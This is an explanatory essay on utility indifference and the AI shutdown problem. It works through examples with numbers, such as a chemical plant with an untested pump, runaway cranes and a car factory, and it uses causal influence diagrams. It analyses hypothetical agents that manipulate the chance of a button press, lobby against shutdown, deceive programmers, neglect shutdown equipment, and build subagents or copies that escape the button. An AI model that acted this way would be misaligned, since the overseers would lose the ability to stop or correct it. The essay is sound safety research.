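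In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be good news, because people without the gene are more likely to refuse, but it would not get rid of the gene. The coin plays the same role as the gene. If the arm exists and the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, but the arm did not cause it to.

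The indifferent agent resembles an evidential decision theorist only in part. It goes wrong because the compensation treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. An evidential decision theorist maximising U_N would score both actions at 5 and have no reason to build the arm, because it treats its own act as evidence, and building an arm is no evidence about the coin. Turning the indifferent agent into a causal decision theorist would not fix the design, because the arm does cause a press when the coin lands tails, and under U the agent does receive 10 when that happens.

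The indifferent agent assumes that the button has not been pressed but still believes that the arm works, so it concludes that the coin must have landed heads. This is not the same as falsely believing that nobody will press the button. An agent that believed the arm would jam would still expect tails half the time, so it would score the arm at 5. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix this flaw, but left the details to future work.

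### When a press is certain

If an action makes a press certain, the average U_N over the outcomes without a press is undefined. Armstrong could guard against this with a quantum event, but that precaution is unavailable when people press the button, because a capable agent may be able to predict them.

Holtman's agent routinely runs into this problem, because it has a perfect model of its toy world and knows exactly when people will press. To get the simulation to run, Holtman gave every undefined average a value of zero. The agent then diverted some of its car production into lobbying for a later press, at every level of lobbying power tested. In the earlier example, f becomes 0 − 3, so a press is worth 3 − 3 = 0, and the agent has a strong motive to avoid it. Holtman notes that no other constant would work either. A constant doesn't change with the agent's prospects, and the fixed payoff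 for shutting down had the same flaw.

When a press is almost certain, the agent's average over outcomes without a press is still defined, but it depends on very unlikely events. If only a fire or a power cut ever stopped the programmers from switching the agent off in the evening, the agent would plan its evenings entirely for fires and power cuts. The lottery agent deliberately creates a similar situation, since its plan leaves only one outcome in ten million without a press.

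Holtman also tried removing the condition, so that f became the plain average of U_N minus the plain average of U_S after the agent's last action. This made the calculation well defined, and the agent stopped lobbying when its lobbying power was low, but when its power was high, it lobbied for an earlier press. The new formula counts the last action before the press twice, once under each utility function. If the agent lobbies while building nine petrol cars in that action, the cars are worth 2 each under U_N and −2 each under U_S, so the subtraction gives it an unearned bonus of 18 − (−18) = 36. The agent values earlier rewards more, so it gives up some car production to get the bonus sooner.

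## Why does an indifferent agent let its shutdown mechanism decay?

An indifferent agent lets its shutdown mechanism decay because it will not use even the smallest amount of resources to maintain it. Machinery wears out and software needs rewriting, so maintenance nearly always takes some resources. Unlike managing the news, this neglect doesn't require the agent to have some way of tying button presses to good or bad luck.

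### Theorem 6

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant with a backup cooling pump that isn't used in normal operation. If the agent shuts the plant down while the pump is broken, the reactor explodes. For its first action, the agent can test and repair the pump, or skip the test and spend the time on production. Testing is worth 100 under U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button, and 0 under U_S if someone does. Skipping the test is worth 100.01 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and −1,000,000 under U_S if someone does.

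Let vN(a) be the average of U_N over the outcomes in which nobody presses the button after first action a, and vS(a) the average of U_S over the outcomes in which somebody does. Soares and colleagues compare two first actions, one with the higher vN and the other with the higher vS. By their Theorem 6, the agent prefers the one with the higher vN, however small its advantage in vN and however large its disadvantage in vS. This follows from the identity derived earlier, because f(a) = vN(a) − vS(a) cancels vS out of the action's expected utility, leaving vN(a) whatever the chance of a press.

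| First action | Value if no press | U_S after a press | Compensation f | Value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the pump | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Skip the test | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100.01 | 100.01 |

The agent skips the test even if it is 99% sure that somebody will press the button. Its utility function pays it in full for the explosion, though the payment does nothing to stop the explosion. Without f, an agent using the plain mixture of U_N and U_S would test the pump as long as the chance of a press was above about one in 100 million. (It would also fight to prevent the press, which would cut its payoff from 100 to 0.)

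Adding a penalty for explosions to U_N would not help, because the explosion happens only after the button is pressed, and vN excludes every outcome in which that happens. Once the button is pressed, the agent maximises U_S and tries to shut down safely, as its designers intend, but the pump is already broken.

Holtman reproduced the effect in the simulated car factory. The agent needs the electric line after the button press, but a physical process was due to disable that line at time step 10. The agent could stop the process at step 3 by building one car fewer. An agent without compensation did so, but the compensated agent did not, and it produced nothing after step 10.

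### A broken signal and a broken response

A shutdown mechanism can fail because the agent never receives the signal, or because it receives the signal and can't respond properly. The theorems imply that the agent neglects both faults, but for different reasons. This division is an inference from the theorems, although Carey and Everitt draw nearly the same distinction when they note that indifferent agents need not preserve equipment used only in shutdown or make sure they receive the correct instruction.

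Suppose the wire between the button and the agent has corroded, so that a press almost never gets through. In the 2015 model, Press is the event that the agent observes a press. Mending the wire might raise the probability of Press from one in a million to 30%, but the agent's score doesn't depend on that probability. If the repair would lower its score by 0.01, the agent leaves the wire alone.

This assumes that the programmers are equally likely to press the button whether things are going well or badly, as measured by U_N. If they tend to press after setbacks, a working wire raises the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to repair it. If they tend to press after successes, the agent is better off with the wire broken. In the earlier example of a project whose success would alarm the programmers, the agent would give up almost 37 units of utility to cut the wire.

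The broken cooling pump is a fault in the agent's response to the shutdown button. Repairing it doesn't change the chance that the button is pressed. It does change how well the agent scores under U_S after a press, but the correction term f cancels that difference, so the prospect of shutdown gives the agent no reason to repair the pump. Carey and Everitt's proof of obedience assumes that this kind of fault doesn't occur.

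A dead wire is easier to find than a dead pump, because the programmers can press the button on a quiet day and see whether the agent stops, while the same test on the plant would blow it up. Designers can also make the signal fail safely. In one of Holtman's designs, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to go on using its normal goal, and the agent treats their absence as a button press. A corroded wire would then shut the agent down when nobody wanted it to, which is a nuisance but not a danger unless the response is broken too.

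An agent whose shutdown button has a broken wire can still satisfy the first three desiderata, because it has never disobeyed a press that it observed and has done nothing to prevent or cause one. Researchers who narrow the shutdown problem can therefore leave out maintenance. Thorstad, for example, sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures to focus on whether agents tolerate being turned off.

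### Neglect and sabotage

A working button and a dead one are worth the same to an indifferent agent, except when a press carries good or bad news, so the side effects of tampering determine whether it tampers. Holtman tested this by giving the factory agent two extra actions at one time step, one that pressed the button and one that permanently disabled it. If either action cut that step's production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent. If production rose by 1%, a tenth of a car, it would press or disable the button.

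*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses two small games. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximise a person's reward while inferring from their behaviour what that reward is. In both games there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error, a kind of mistake that removes the reasons CIRL gives the AI to obey. The AI has a hard-coded rule to shut down if a person tells it to while it is in a "button state", and for shutting down it receives whatever it expected to earn once it reached that state. It can also take a detour around the button state.

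In the first game, the detour slightly lowers the AI's payoff, so a faulty AI goes through the button state and shuts down on request. The person's payoff is 1 if the AI works properly and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9. In the second game, the detour slightly raises the AI's payoff, because the AI can put the button's physical or computational parts to another use. The faulty AI now always takes the detour. In one game out of twenty, the AI is faulty and the person has preferences under which its plan gives them −50. These games contribute −2.5 to the person's average payoff, and no game can give them more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions they give.

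Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the button is just as realistic as a small loss. Designers can influence which one the agent faces. Holtman suggests building the agent and its button so that tampering takes substantial resources. Making the shutdown mechanism out of parts the agent needs for its normal work should also help. For example, a delivery robot that brakes at every corner will maintain its brakes even if it is indifferent to stopping on command. Equipment is most vulnerable when it sits idle until a shutdown and contains something useful to the agent.

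The compensating reward in Carey's games is based only on what the AI expects after it reaches the button state, so the AI can still gain by staying away. Carey considers a stricter version that gives the AI whatever it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. The AI would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. Carey argues against having the AI let the person decide whenever it is indifferent, because it would be indifferent every time it could shut down or change the chance of a shutdown. Deferring in all these cases would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

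This reply does not apply to the agent of Soares and colleagues. That agent is indifferent between two first actions only if they have exactly the same vN, so a rule that breaks ties in favour of the shutdown mechanism would leave most of its autonomy intact. But the rule would rarely help. It would make the agent test the pump if testing did not lower vN, and a gain of 0.01 from skipping the test would override it.

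### The minus sign in the compensation

Arbital attributes a more general version of this criticism to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of the authors of the 2015 paper. It concerns an offset that the agent receives after a press. An older draft of the entry on the online forum LessWrong gives the formula:

offset = (the most U_N the agent can expect to achieve) − (the most U_S the agent can expect to achieve)

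U_S appears with a minus sign, which breaks Arbital's rule of thumb, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." An agent that makes several decisions in a row recalculates the offset as its prospects change. The argument is that the agent goes wrong whether or not it takes this recalculation into account.

Suppose first that the agent judges the future by today's offset. The plant's normal operation is worth 100 today and a safe shutdown is worth 0, so the offset added when the shutdown button is pressed is 100. Tomorrow the price of the plant's product may jump and make normal operation worth 1,000. Tomorrow's agent would then use an offset of 1,000 and not mind a press of the button. Today's agent still values a press at 0 + 100 = 100, so it wants tomorrow's agent to resist one. If it can rewrite itself, it will freeze the offset at 100. It then becomes an agent with a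 fixed payoff for shutting down and has all the flaws of that design.

If the agent does build future recalculations into its present utility function, skipping the pump test lowers the best U_S it can achieve by 1,000,000. The offset rises by the same amount, because that U_S is subtracted in it. The two changes cancel, so the agent behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function. The compensation f in the 2015 formula works this way, since it depends on the first action, so Theorem 6 is this half of the argument in a setting with only two actions.

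Removing the penalty half of f would leave only the bonus. If p is the chance of a press, the agent's expected utility would then be vN + p × vS. The agent would test the pump, because an explosion would lower vS. But it would again have a reason to influence the press, as in the earlier bonus-only example.

Keeping part of the penalty doesn't avoid the trade-off. If the plant's agent received only 90% of f, a press would be worth 0 + 90 = 90 after testing the pump and −1,000,000 + 900,090 = −99,910 after skipping the test. The agent would test the pump, but it would also prefer the 100 it gets without a press to the 90 it gets with one. When Holtman gave the factory agent 90% of its compensation, it took account of what would happen after the press, but it also lobbied twice to delay the press.

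Soares and colleagues expected neglect to be harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for utility it destroys in the shutdown case seems central to how the method balances that case against the one without a shutdown.

Arbital concludes that a self-modifying AI will not keep its shutdown function. Holtman shows that this depends on which U_S value the designers subtract when they calculate the compensation. The 2015 formula subtracts the U_S that the agent actually expects after a press. Holtman's version subtracts the U_S that an agent with its shutdown goal intact would get from the same situation. Suppose the plant's agent could gain 0.01 by deleting its shutdown code, and that carrying on after a press would be worth −1,000,000 under U_S. An agent with its shutdown goal intact would get 0, so the compensation in Holtman's version is only 100.01 − 0. A press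 is then worth about −999,900, so the agent keeps the code if there is a realistic chance of a press.

The broken pump is different because even an agent with its shutdown goal intact would blow up the plant. The designers again subtract −1,000,000, which cancels the loss. Holtman's version therefore protects the agent's goals but not its equipment, which is why the factory agent let the electric line fail. Armstrong similarly expected in 2010 that a self-improving AI would normally replace its indifferent utility function only with another indifferent one. But an agent can preserve such a function and still lose the ability to shut down, because the function puts no value on that ability.

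### How much should the agent pay to stay correctable?

Carey's list of requirements for a shutdown module includes "some small incentive" for the AI to keep it around. Any such incentive conflicts with the fifth desideratum, that the agent otherwise maximises U_N. A U_N-maximiser prefers 100.01 to 100, whatever would happen after a press, so an agent that gives up the 0.01 to test its pump is not choosing as a U_N-maximiser would. Soares and colleagues conclude that acting exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press directly conflicts with the fourth desideratum, which they read as requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour. On this reading, any formula that met the fifth desideratum to the letter would produce the neglect, so the cause is not a mistake in the definition of f.

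The fifth desideratum therefore has to be relaxed, but it isn't clear how far. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort the agent should put into keeping itself able to shut down. They reject the answer "at all costs", because the agent might then use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

An obvious compromise is to have the agent maximise vN + w × vS, where w is a fixed weight that the designers choose. Any w above one in 100 million would make the agent test the pump in the original example. But suppose the pump has a 1% chance of failing, and each test halves that chance and lowers vN by 1. With w = 1, the agent runs 13 tests, because a fourteenth would lower vN by more than it raised vS. If the designers had multiplied every number in U_S by ten, the agent would run 16. The compensation had made the scale of U_S irrelevant, but with a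 fixed w the designers have to get it right again. This formula also gives the two utility functions fixed weights, so the agent could treat the button as an outcome pump.

Holtman instead adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal goal for any step at which an agent pursuing the shutdown goal could not achieve a certain minimum on that goal. The penalty is in the normal goal, so it applies whether or not anyone presses the button and gives the agent no reason to influence the press. In the plant, with the minimum set at −10, skipping the test would be worth 100.01 − 10,000, so the agent would test the pump. In the factory simulation, the agent with this penalty gave up the one car to save the electric line. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent maintain whatever a minimally successful shutdown needs, and makes an exception to the fifth for the penalty.

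The minimum standard gives the agent no reason to improve a shutdown that already meets it. The agent also has no reason to mend the wire to the button, because the penalty depends on what an agent already pursuing the shutdown goal could achieve, and such an agent doesn't need the signal. Discussing a similar penalty for changes to the agent's reward function, Holtman warns that setting it too high would make the agent pour resources into protecting itself from giant meteorites. An attacker could also extract payments from such an agent with threats that were not very credible.

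## How do subagents and successors put an indifferent agent's work beyond the button?

A shutdown button wired to an agent doesn't stop the programs and machines the agent has handed work to unless they respond to the button as well, just as closing a word processor in the middle of a print job doesn't stop the printer. The fourth desideratum requires the agent to build only subagents and successors that obey shutdown, but utility indifference gives it no reason to do so.

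### Software for heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the new software that controls all the heavy machinery. The agent could design the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but that takes programming time and computing power it could otherwise spend on the building. By Theorem 4, it won't spend any time or computing power on making the machines stop.

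The designers can try to make U_S penalise runaway machines, but f cancels the penalty. If U_S depended only on the agent's second action, as the fixed payoff for shutting down does, an agent could leave fifty cranes running, power down its own computer and collect the full payoff. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on the first action too, which allows a penalty for building something nobody can stop. But if runaway cranes lower the value of a press by 10,000 under U_S, f rises by 10,000, and the agent loses nothing, just as it lost nothing by neglecting the cooling pump (Theorem 6).

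An engineer could inspect the pump because it already existed, but the crane software doesn't exist until the agent writes it. The people on site may never learn that the agent left anything out.

### Escaping the button and ignoring it

An ordinary U_N-maximiser would build machines without a stop routine so that its work would continue after the button is pressed. The indifferent agent has no such motive, but it may build the same machines because they take fewer resources to build.

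Suppose the finished building is worth 500 under U_N, and there is a 30% chance that someone presses the button. If the machines stop when it is pressed, the unfinished building is worth nothing. If they ignore the button, they finish the building either way. In one case, the agent has to write the stop routine itself and loses 0.2 utility by doing so. In the other, the machines come with a stop routine, and the agent loses 0.2 utility if it removes it.

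| Case | Agent | Score if the machines stop | Score if they keep going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the routine costs 0.2 | U_N-maximiser | 0.7 × 499.8 ≈ 349.9 | 500 | keep going |
| Writing the routine costs 0.2 | Indifferent agent | 499.8 | 500 | keep going |
| Removing the routine costs 0.2 | U_N-maximiser | 0.7 × 500 = 350 | 499.8 | keep going |
| Removing the routine costs 0.2 | Indifferent agent | 500 | 499.8 | stop |

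The U_N-maximiser would give up almost 150 to remove a stop routine, while the indifferent agent would give up nothing. Designers could therefore often secure the indifferent agent's obedience by supplying machines that stop by default. That would be a gain, but it is hard to extend to everything a capable agent might build. An agent that writes all the software for a building site makes thousands of small design choices, and in each one that matters, the obedient option has to use the fewest resources.

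In the first case, the cranes go on lifting after people press the button, whichever agent they are dealing with. The agents do behave differently after the press, because the indifferent agent now pursues U_S and will try to stop the cranes if it still can. But it had no reason beforehand to leave itself a way to stop them.

Compensation removes an indifferent agent's own motive to resist shutdown, but the agent may still build a subagent that has that motive. The easiest goal to give a subagent is probably U_N alone, and a subagent with that goal has the usual reasons to deceive the programmers or keep them from pressing the button. Suppose giving the subagent the full indifferent utility function would take work worth 2 units of utility, while a subagent with U_N alone would waste 1.5 units protecting itself. The parent would then build the subagent with U_N alone. The subagent's deceptions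 change the chance of a press, but that chance doesn't affect the parent's score unless a press is evidence that things will go better or worse.

### Upgrades, successors and copies

An agent that rewrites its own code is in much the same position as one that writes software for cranes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats making tools, building successors and improving oneself as a single problem called robust delegation. To such an agent, its future self is another part of the environment. Soares and colleagues apply Theorem 6 in the same way, concluding that an indifferent agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its source code won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour.

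If each new version of an agent has a 5% chance of finding that dropping the link to the button takes fewer resources than carrying it over, the chance that the link survives twenty upgrades is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Once the link is dropped, later versions have no reason to restore it.

The indifferent utility function gives a higher score to a successor without U_S whenever that successor is slightly better at U_N. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals from change doesn't rule this out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind that argument: the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification will change its behaviour, and the utility function itself doesn't endorse the modification. The third assumption fails here. Holtman's later design gives the agent an incentive to protect the parts that make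 it correctable.

Subagents can obey a shutdown command only if they receive it. The same review gives the example of an agent that runs copies of its own source code on other machines. These copies "may not get the message" when people shut down the original, and if they make copies in turn, they could spread like a virus. Suppose an agent starts three copies, each copy starts three more, and so on for five rounds, with 243 copies in the last round. If each copy has a 95% chance of receiving the command from a parent that has it, about 55 of those 243 keep running. Designers could instead have every copy halt unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, but an indifferent agent that found this requirement inconvenient would leave it out of the copies it made.

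*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also lists inheritance among the things that indifference methods fail to ensure. It proposes an alternative and proves that, when agents built this way create copies of themselves, the probability of a safety violation stays below a bound if the errors in learning and planning are small.

### Penalties for building agents without buttons

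An obvious repair is to deduct utility whenever the agent builds something that has no shutdown button. The deduction must be in U_N, because f would cancel it if it were in U_S. With a deduction of 50, the construction agent would write its stop routine, since doing so lowers its utility by only 0.2.

The designers now have to define "building an agent" and "having a shutdown button". The agent might rent cranes from a contractor whose control system has no link to the button. It might run the cranes unattended on a fixed timetable, which may not count as an agent. It might install a button that pauses the cranes for five seconds. If any of these options gets around the definitions and lowers the agent's utility by less than 0.2, the agent prefers it to writing a proper stop routine.

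Soares and colleagues illustrate this objection to penalties with a toaster comparison. They aim it at agents that already want to resist or deceive their programmers, and it has less force against an indifferent one. The U_N-maximiser would gain almost 150 by finding a gap in the definition, while the indifferent agent would gain at most 0.2. A modest penalty with a reasonable definition might therefore hold for stop routines that sacrifice little utility. It would be less secure if obeying sacrificed more, for instance if a safe stop required every crane to work 3% more slowly. The agent could also get around the button without trying to. A search for the cheapest way to put up a building can turn up a design that falls outside the definition, and the cranes will be as hard to stop as if the agent had intended it.

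### Shutdown at all costs

Instead of listing forbidden designs, designers could order the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else. Soares and colleagues rejected this order because it could leave the agent endlessly checking that it had done so.

The agent never stops checking because no test gives complete certainty. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt that its cranes will halt, and each test halves the doubt. The doubt is about one in 100,000 after ten tests and about one in 100 million after twenty. The order ranks any further reduction above any amount of building, so the agent runs a twenty-first test. It might also build machines to do the testing, and then it would have to test those. By contrast, when U_S had a fixed weight in the pump example, the agent stopped after 13 or 16 tests, depending on the scale of U_S.

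An agent under an absolute order to build only machines that obey the shutdown button could comply by building nothing. This meets the fourth desideratum, that any subagents and successors it builds also obey shutdown, but fails the fifth, that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal. An absolute order could even lead the agent to resist its programmers if they wanted to replace the old shutdown mechanism with a better one.

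### What counts as shutting down?

Even an agent willing to make its machines obey the shutdown button needs to know what they should do after a press. Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent running on a single computer, with little past contact with the outside world, could save its state to disk and turn off the power. Shutting down their construction agent is harder. If it stops controlling its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started to build, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials, it might pour the site's solvents into a river. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, in which an agent satisfies the letter of a goal in a way its designers never wanted.

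Carey and Everitt describe a system that runs an electricity network, where pulling the plug could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These aims can conflict. Arbital describes a shutdown goal of halting current tasks with as little further impact as possible and then going quiet, but handing over a power grid safely may take a lot of further action. During the handover, the agent is still capable and is now pursuing U_S, which may itself contain mistakes, and the 2015 model has no second button for this stage.

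*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. An agent dies when it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If its model of the world gives one next observation a 70% chance and another a 20% chance, and allows no others, the missing 10% is its estimated chance of dying.

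Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0. This is again a fixed payoff for shutting down, whose value of zero follows from the mathematics.

The definition of death covers only the agent's own observations and actions, so the construction agent would be dead as soon as its program stopped, even if its cranes were still moving. Such an agent also gives no weight to anything after its death, so it would have no reason to leave machines working on its behalf, as Yudkowsky's cauldron robot does, or to make them safe before it died. Martin and colleagues suggest that a death-seeking agent might usefully destroy itself before it became dangerously intelligent, but they concede that giving it a relatively safe way to do so is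 a significant design challenge.

When an agent can be copied, it is unclear whose end counts as the agent's own. In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau (2014) places programs in numbered slots, which stand for computers or robot bodies, and lets the environment copy or delete the programs. Orseau finds several reasonable ways to define which future an agent should care about. A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies, while a slot-centred agent counts only what happens in its own slot.

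In one experiment, the agent can have itself copied into a second slot. The copy then earns a reward, while the original earns nothing and disappears one step later. The slot-centred agent refuses, however large the reward, as long as staying would earn it some reward. The copy-centred agent accepts if the reward is large enough. If it values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's, the copy has to earn more than 11 times what the agent would get by staying, and at 0.99 it has to earn more than 101 times as much. Ordinary AIXI takes whichever option gives more reward and never expects to be the one that disappears.

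Orseau wrote about personal identity and ruled out interaction between copies, so these results don't describe an agent that delegates tasks. But they show that deleting the program in one slot ends everything a slot-centred agent cares about, while a copy-centred agent may still have a future elsewhere, so a button wired to a single computer can't be relied on to stop a copy-centred agent. Carey and Everitt avoid the question of which program is the agent by counting a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too.

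## What do causal diagrams show about the incentives of an indifferent agent?

The rule that a system has shut down only when its subagents have too is part of a general model of the shutdown problem, which Carey and Everitt draw as a causal influence diagram. Each flaw so far was shown with its own example and numbers. In a diagram, an agent's reasons to influence something often follow from the arrows alone, which makes it easier to list the assumptions that utility indifference needs to work.

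### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities it maximises, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, unless B is a decision node, in which case the agent knows A when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. In the diagram, arrows run from the decision to attendance and from attendance to the test results. Another arrow runs from student illness to attendance. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from the decision through attendance to the results.

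In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, but an effect can still be evidence of its cause. A half-empty lecture hall is evidence that students are ill, although the arrow runs from illness to attendance. But if the dean closes half the seats, the empty places are no evidence of illness, because the dean's order has replaced the usual causes of attendance. Causal modellers write the dean's act as do(attendance = half). To work out its effects, they delete every arrow into attendance, fix its value and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies this operation to a version of the smoking example, in which an underlying condition causes both smoking and cancer. If someone from outside sets whether a person smokes, the condition does not change.

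In the example of the coin and the arm, E[U_N | not Press] is 10 once the arm is built. But E[U_N | do(not Press)] is only 5, because the coin would still land tails half the time if somebody held the button up by force.

### Control incentives

An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if influencing X would raise its utility. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues define this exactly by supposing that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive over X if, under each of its best policies, changing the first copy would change its expected utility.

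For the agent with a fixed payoff of 5 for shutting down, deceiving its programmers was worth 8.6. If the agent made the same effort but the chance of a button press stayed at its default of 0.5, the result would be worth only 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. The other 1.6 comes from the deception's effect on the chance of a press, so this agent has a control incentive over the press.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The lecturer may therefore have a reason to influence attendance. Illness affects the results too, but no path runs from the decision to illness, so the lecturer can't have a control incentive over it.

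If the diagram lacks the relevant path, the agent cannot have the incentive, whatever the numerical values are. If the path exists, the incentive is possible but not certain, because the values may cancel out. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its result is reliable only if the arrows in the diagram are correct. For an agent that makes several decisions, the usual method is to test one decision at a time while treating the others as following a fixed policy. This suits the 2015 model, in which the agent plans backwards.

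### The shutdown problem as a diagram

The backbone of Carey and Everitt's diagram is a single path:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first decision. H is the human's request, with H = 0 if the human asks for shutdown and H = 1 otherwise, so H = 0 corresponds to Press. D2 is the agent's second decision. S is whether the system has shut down, with S = 0 if the AI and all its subagents have stopped. U is the human's own utility, which was not in the 2015 model. Other arrows can run from any of these nodes to any later one.

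The diagram separates D2 from S, so it can represent an agent that tries to stop but can't because D1 started machines that no longer take orders. It can also represent a case where someone pulls the plug, and H determines S whatever the agent decides. Carey and Everitt define U so that 0 is a neutral level, and call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0.

To find the agent's incentives, we have to replace the human's utility in the diagram with the agent's. Carey and Everitt write R^N and R^S for the functions that Soares and colleagues call U_N and U_S. For an agent that maximises U_N, the diagram contains the path D1 → H → D2 → S → U_N, so the agent may have a control incentive over the request, as Omohundro's chess robot did over the socket.

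### What the payment cuts

In this notation the indifferent agent's utility is

H × U_N + (1 − H) × (U_S + f)

(The last line of Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R^N where R^S belongs. An agent built to that line would carry on with its normal goal after a request.)

The formula includes the request H, so the diagram still has an arrow from H to the utility, and the path test still allows a control incentive. The compensating term leaves that arrow in place but makes the expected utility the same with or without a press. In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 either way, so it would still be worth 10 if the chance of a press moved from 0.5 to 0.1, and by the exact definition the control incentive is gone.

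Carey and Everitt show this by adding a row of imagined nodes below the real ones in the diagram, because the agent's first decision, D1, maximises the average of U_N given H = 1. In the imagined row, the request has the value 1, and the second decision, the shutdown and the utility all follow from that. D1 can still affect the later nodes in the row, but no arrow runs from D1 to the imagined request, so the agent has no reason to control the request.

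The redrawing also explains shutdown neglect. The backup cooling pump affects the plant only if someone has asked for a shutdown, and in the imagined row nobody ever does. The pump therefore has no path to the agent's utility, and neither does the stop routine in the crane software. This happens because the imagined request is fixed at 1, which rules out a shutdown, and not because the arrow into the request is cut. Causal indifference also cuts the arrow but keeps both values of the request possible, so under that design the pump would have a path to the agent's utility.

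The redrawn diagram has one inaccuracy, which the agent exploits when it builds the arm. A missing arrow into the request means that something outside the model has set it, as in do(H = 1), but the compensation term f uses the average given that H = 1 is observed. Suppose the agent has built the arm, so that f is 7 and its expected utility is 10. If the button instead behaved as it would had the agent only watched the coin, it would be pressed half the time regardless of how the coin landed. A quarter of the time the coin would land tails with no press, which is worth 0. Every other outcome is worth 10, so the average would fall to 7.5. The arm therefore adds 2.5 to the agent's expected utility through its effect on the request, so the agent has a control incentive over the request despite the compensation.

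Carey and Everitt report, citing earlier work, that indifference methods remove the control incentive over the instruction. Utility indifference does this if nothing apart from the agent's first action affects both the request and U_N. That condition is hard to meet when people press the button because they dislike how things are going.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent can lack a control incentive over the shutdown request and still greatly change the chance of receiving one. The indifferent agent does this when it chooses an action for its slightly higher reward and that action happens to halve the chance of a button press. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition of a control incentive ignores such side effects. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, includes them in the broader term "impact incentives", which covers an agent's tendency to influence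 something either as a means or as a by-product.

Removing an incentive does change behaviour. Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks and may learn to manipulate the user's opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which cuts the causal path through the changed opinions. A reader commenting on *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example with a series of five suggested posts that ends if the user declines a link. The user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. The user follows the first link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on all the rest. The panda series therefore earns an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and the cat series about 0.97. An ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas, while the redesigned algorithm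 ignores the change of opinion and shows cats.

The same reader adds that if every post the algorithm can show changes opinions, opinions will change whatever its reward. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) make a harsher criticism in their own post. Their example is a mobile game that picks a new player's opponent to sell swords. A match changes how the player ranks the swords, but it also teaches the player about the game. A designer may cut the causal path from the match to sales that runs through the ranking and leave the one that runs through this knowledge. They argue that when two such variables carry information about each other, the algorithm can learn to act as if it were manipulating the ranking. The inventors of the control incentive concept agreed that a variable without such an incentive can still be influenced, and they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make that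 clearer.

The shutdown problem has the same structure. Suppose confident progress reports persuade the programmers to give the agent more computers, which raises U_N. A path then runs from D1 through the programmers' beliefs to U_N without passing through the request. Indifference does not remove this path, so the agent still has a control incentive over what the programmers believe. Programmers who believe the confident reports are also less likely to press the button.

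Whether such by-products are dangerous depends on how easily people can be harmed by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, distinguish things that are easy to harm on purpose from things that are easy to harm by accident. A puzzle box opens at once if you press the right spots, but it stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to manipulate something is enough to protect it if it is like the puzzle box, but not if it breaks under ordinary handling. Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how to prove that a system is like the puzzle box. They think it plausible that political beliefs are, because most people can think critically when influences push them in many directions. Programmers who get most of their information about an agent from that agent are in a worse position, because they have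 fewer competing influences.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's own standard looks at behaviour and its consequences, not at incentives. It has three conditions.

- **Obedience**: if someone sets the request to shut down, the system shuts down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance**: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse for them on average than shutting it down.
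- **Caution**: shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off than the neutral baseline on average, so that E[U if S = 0] is at least 0.

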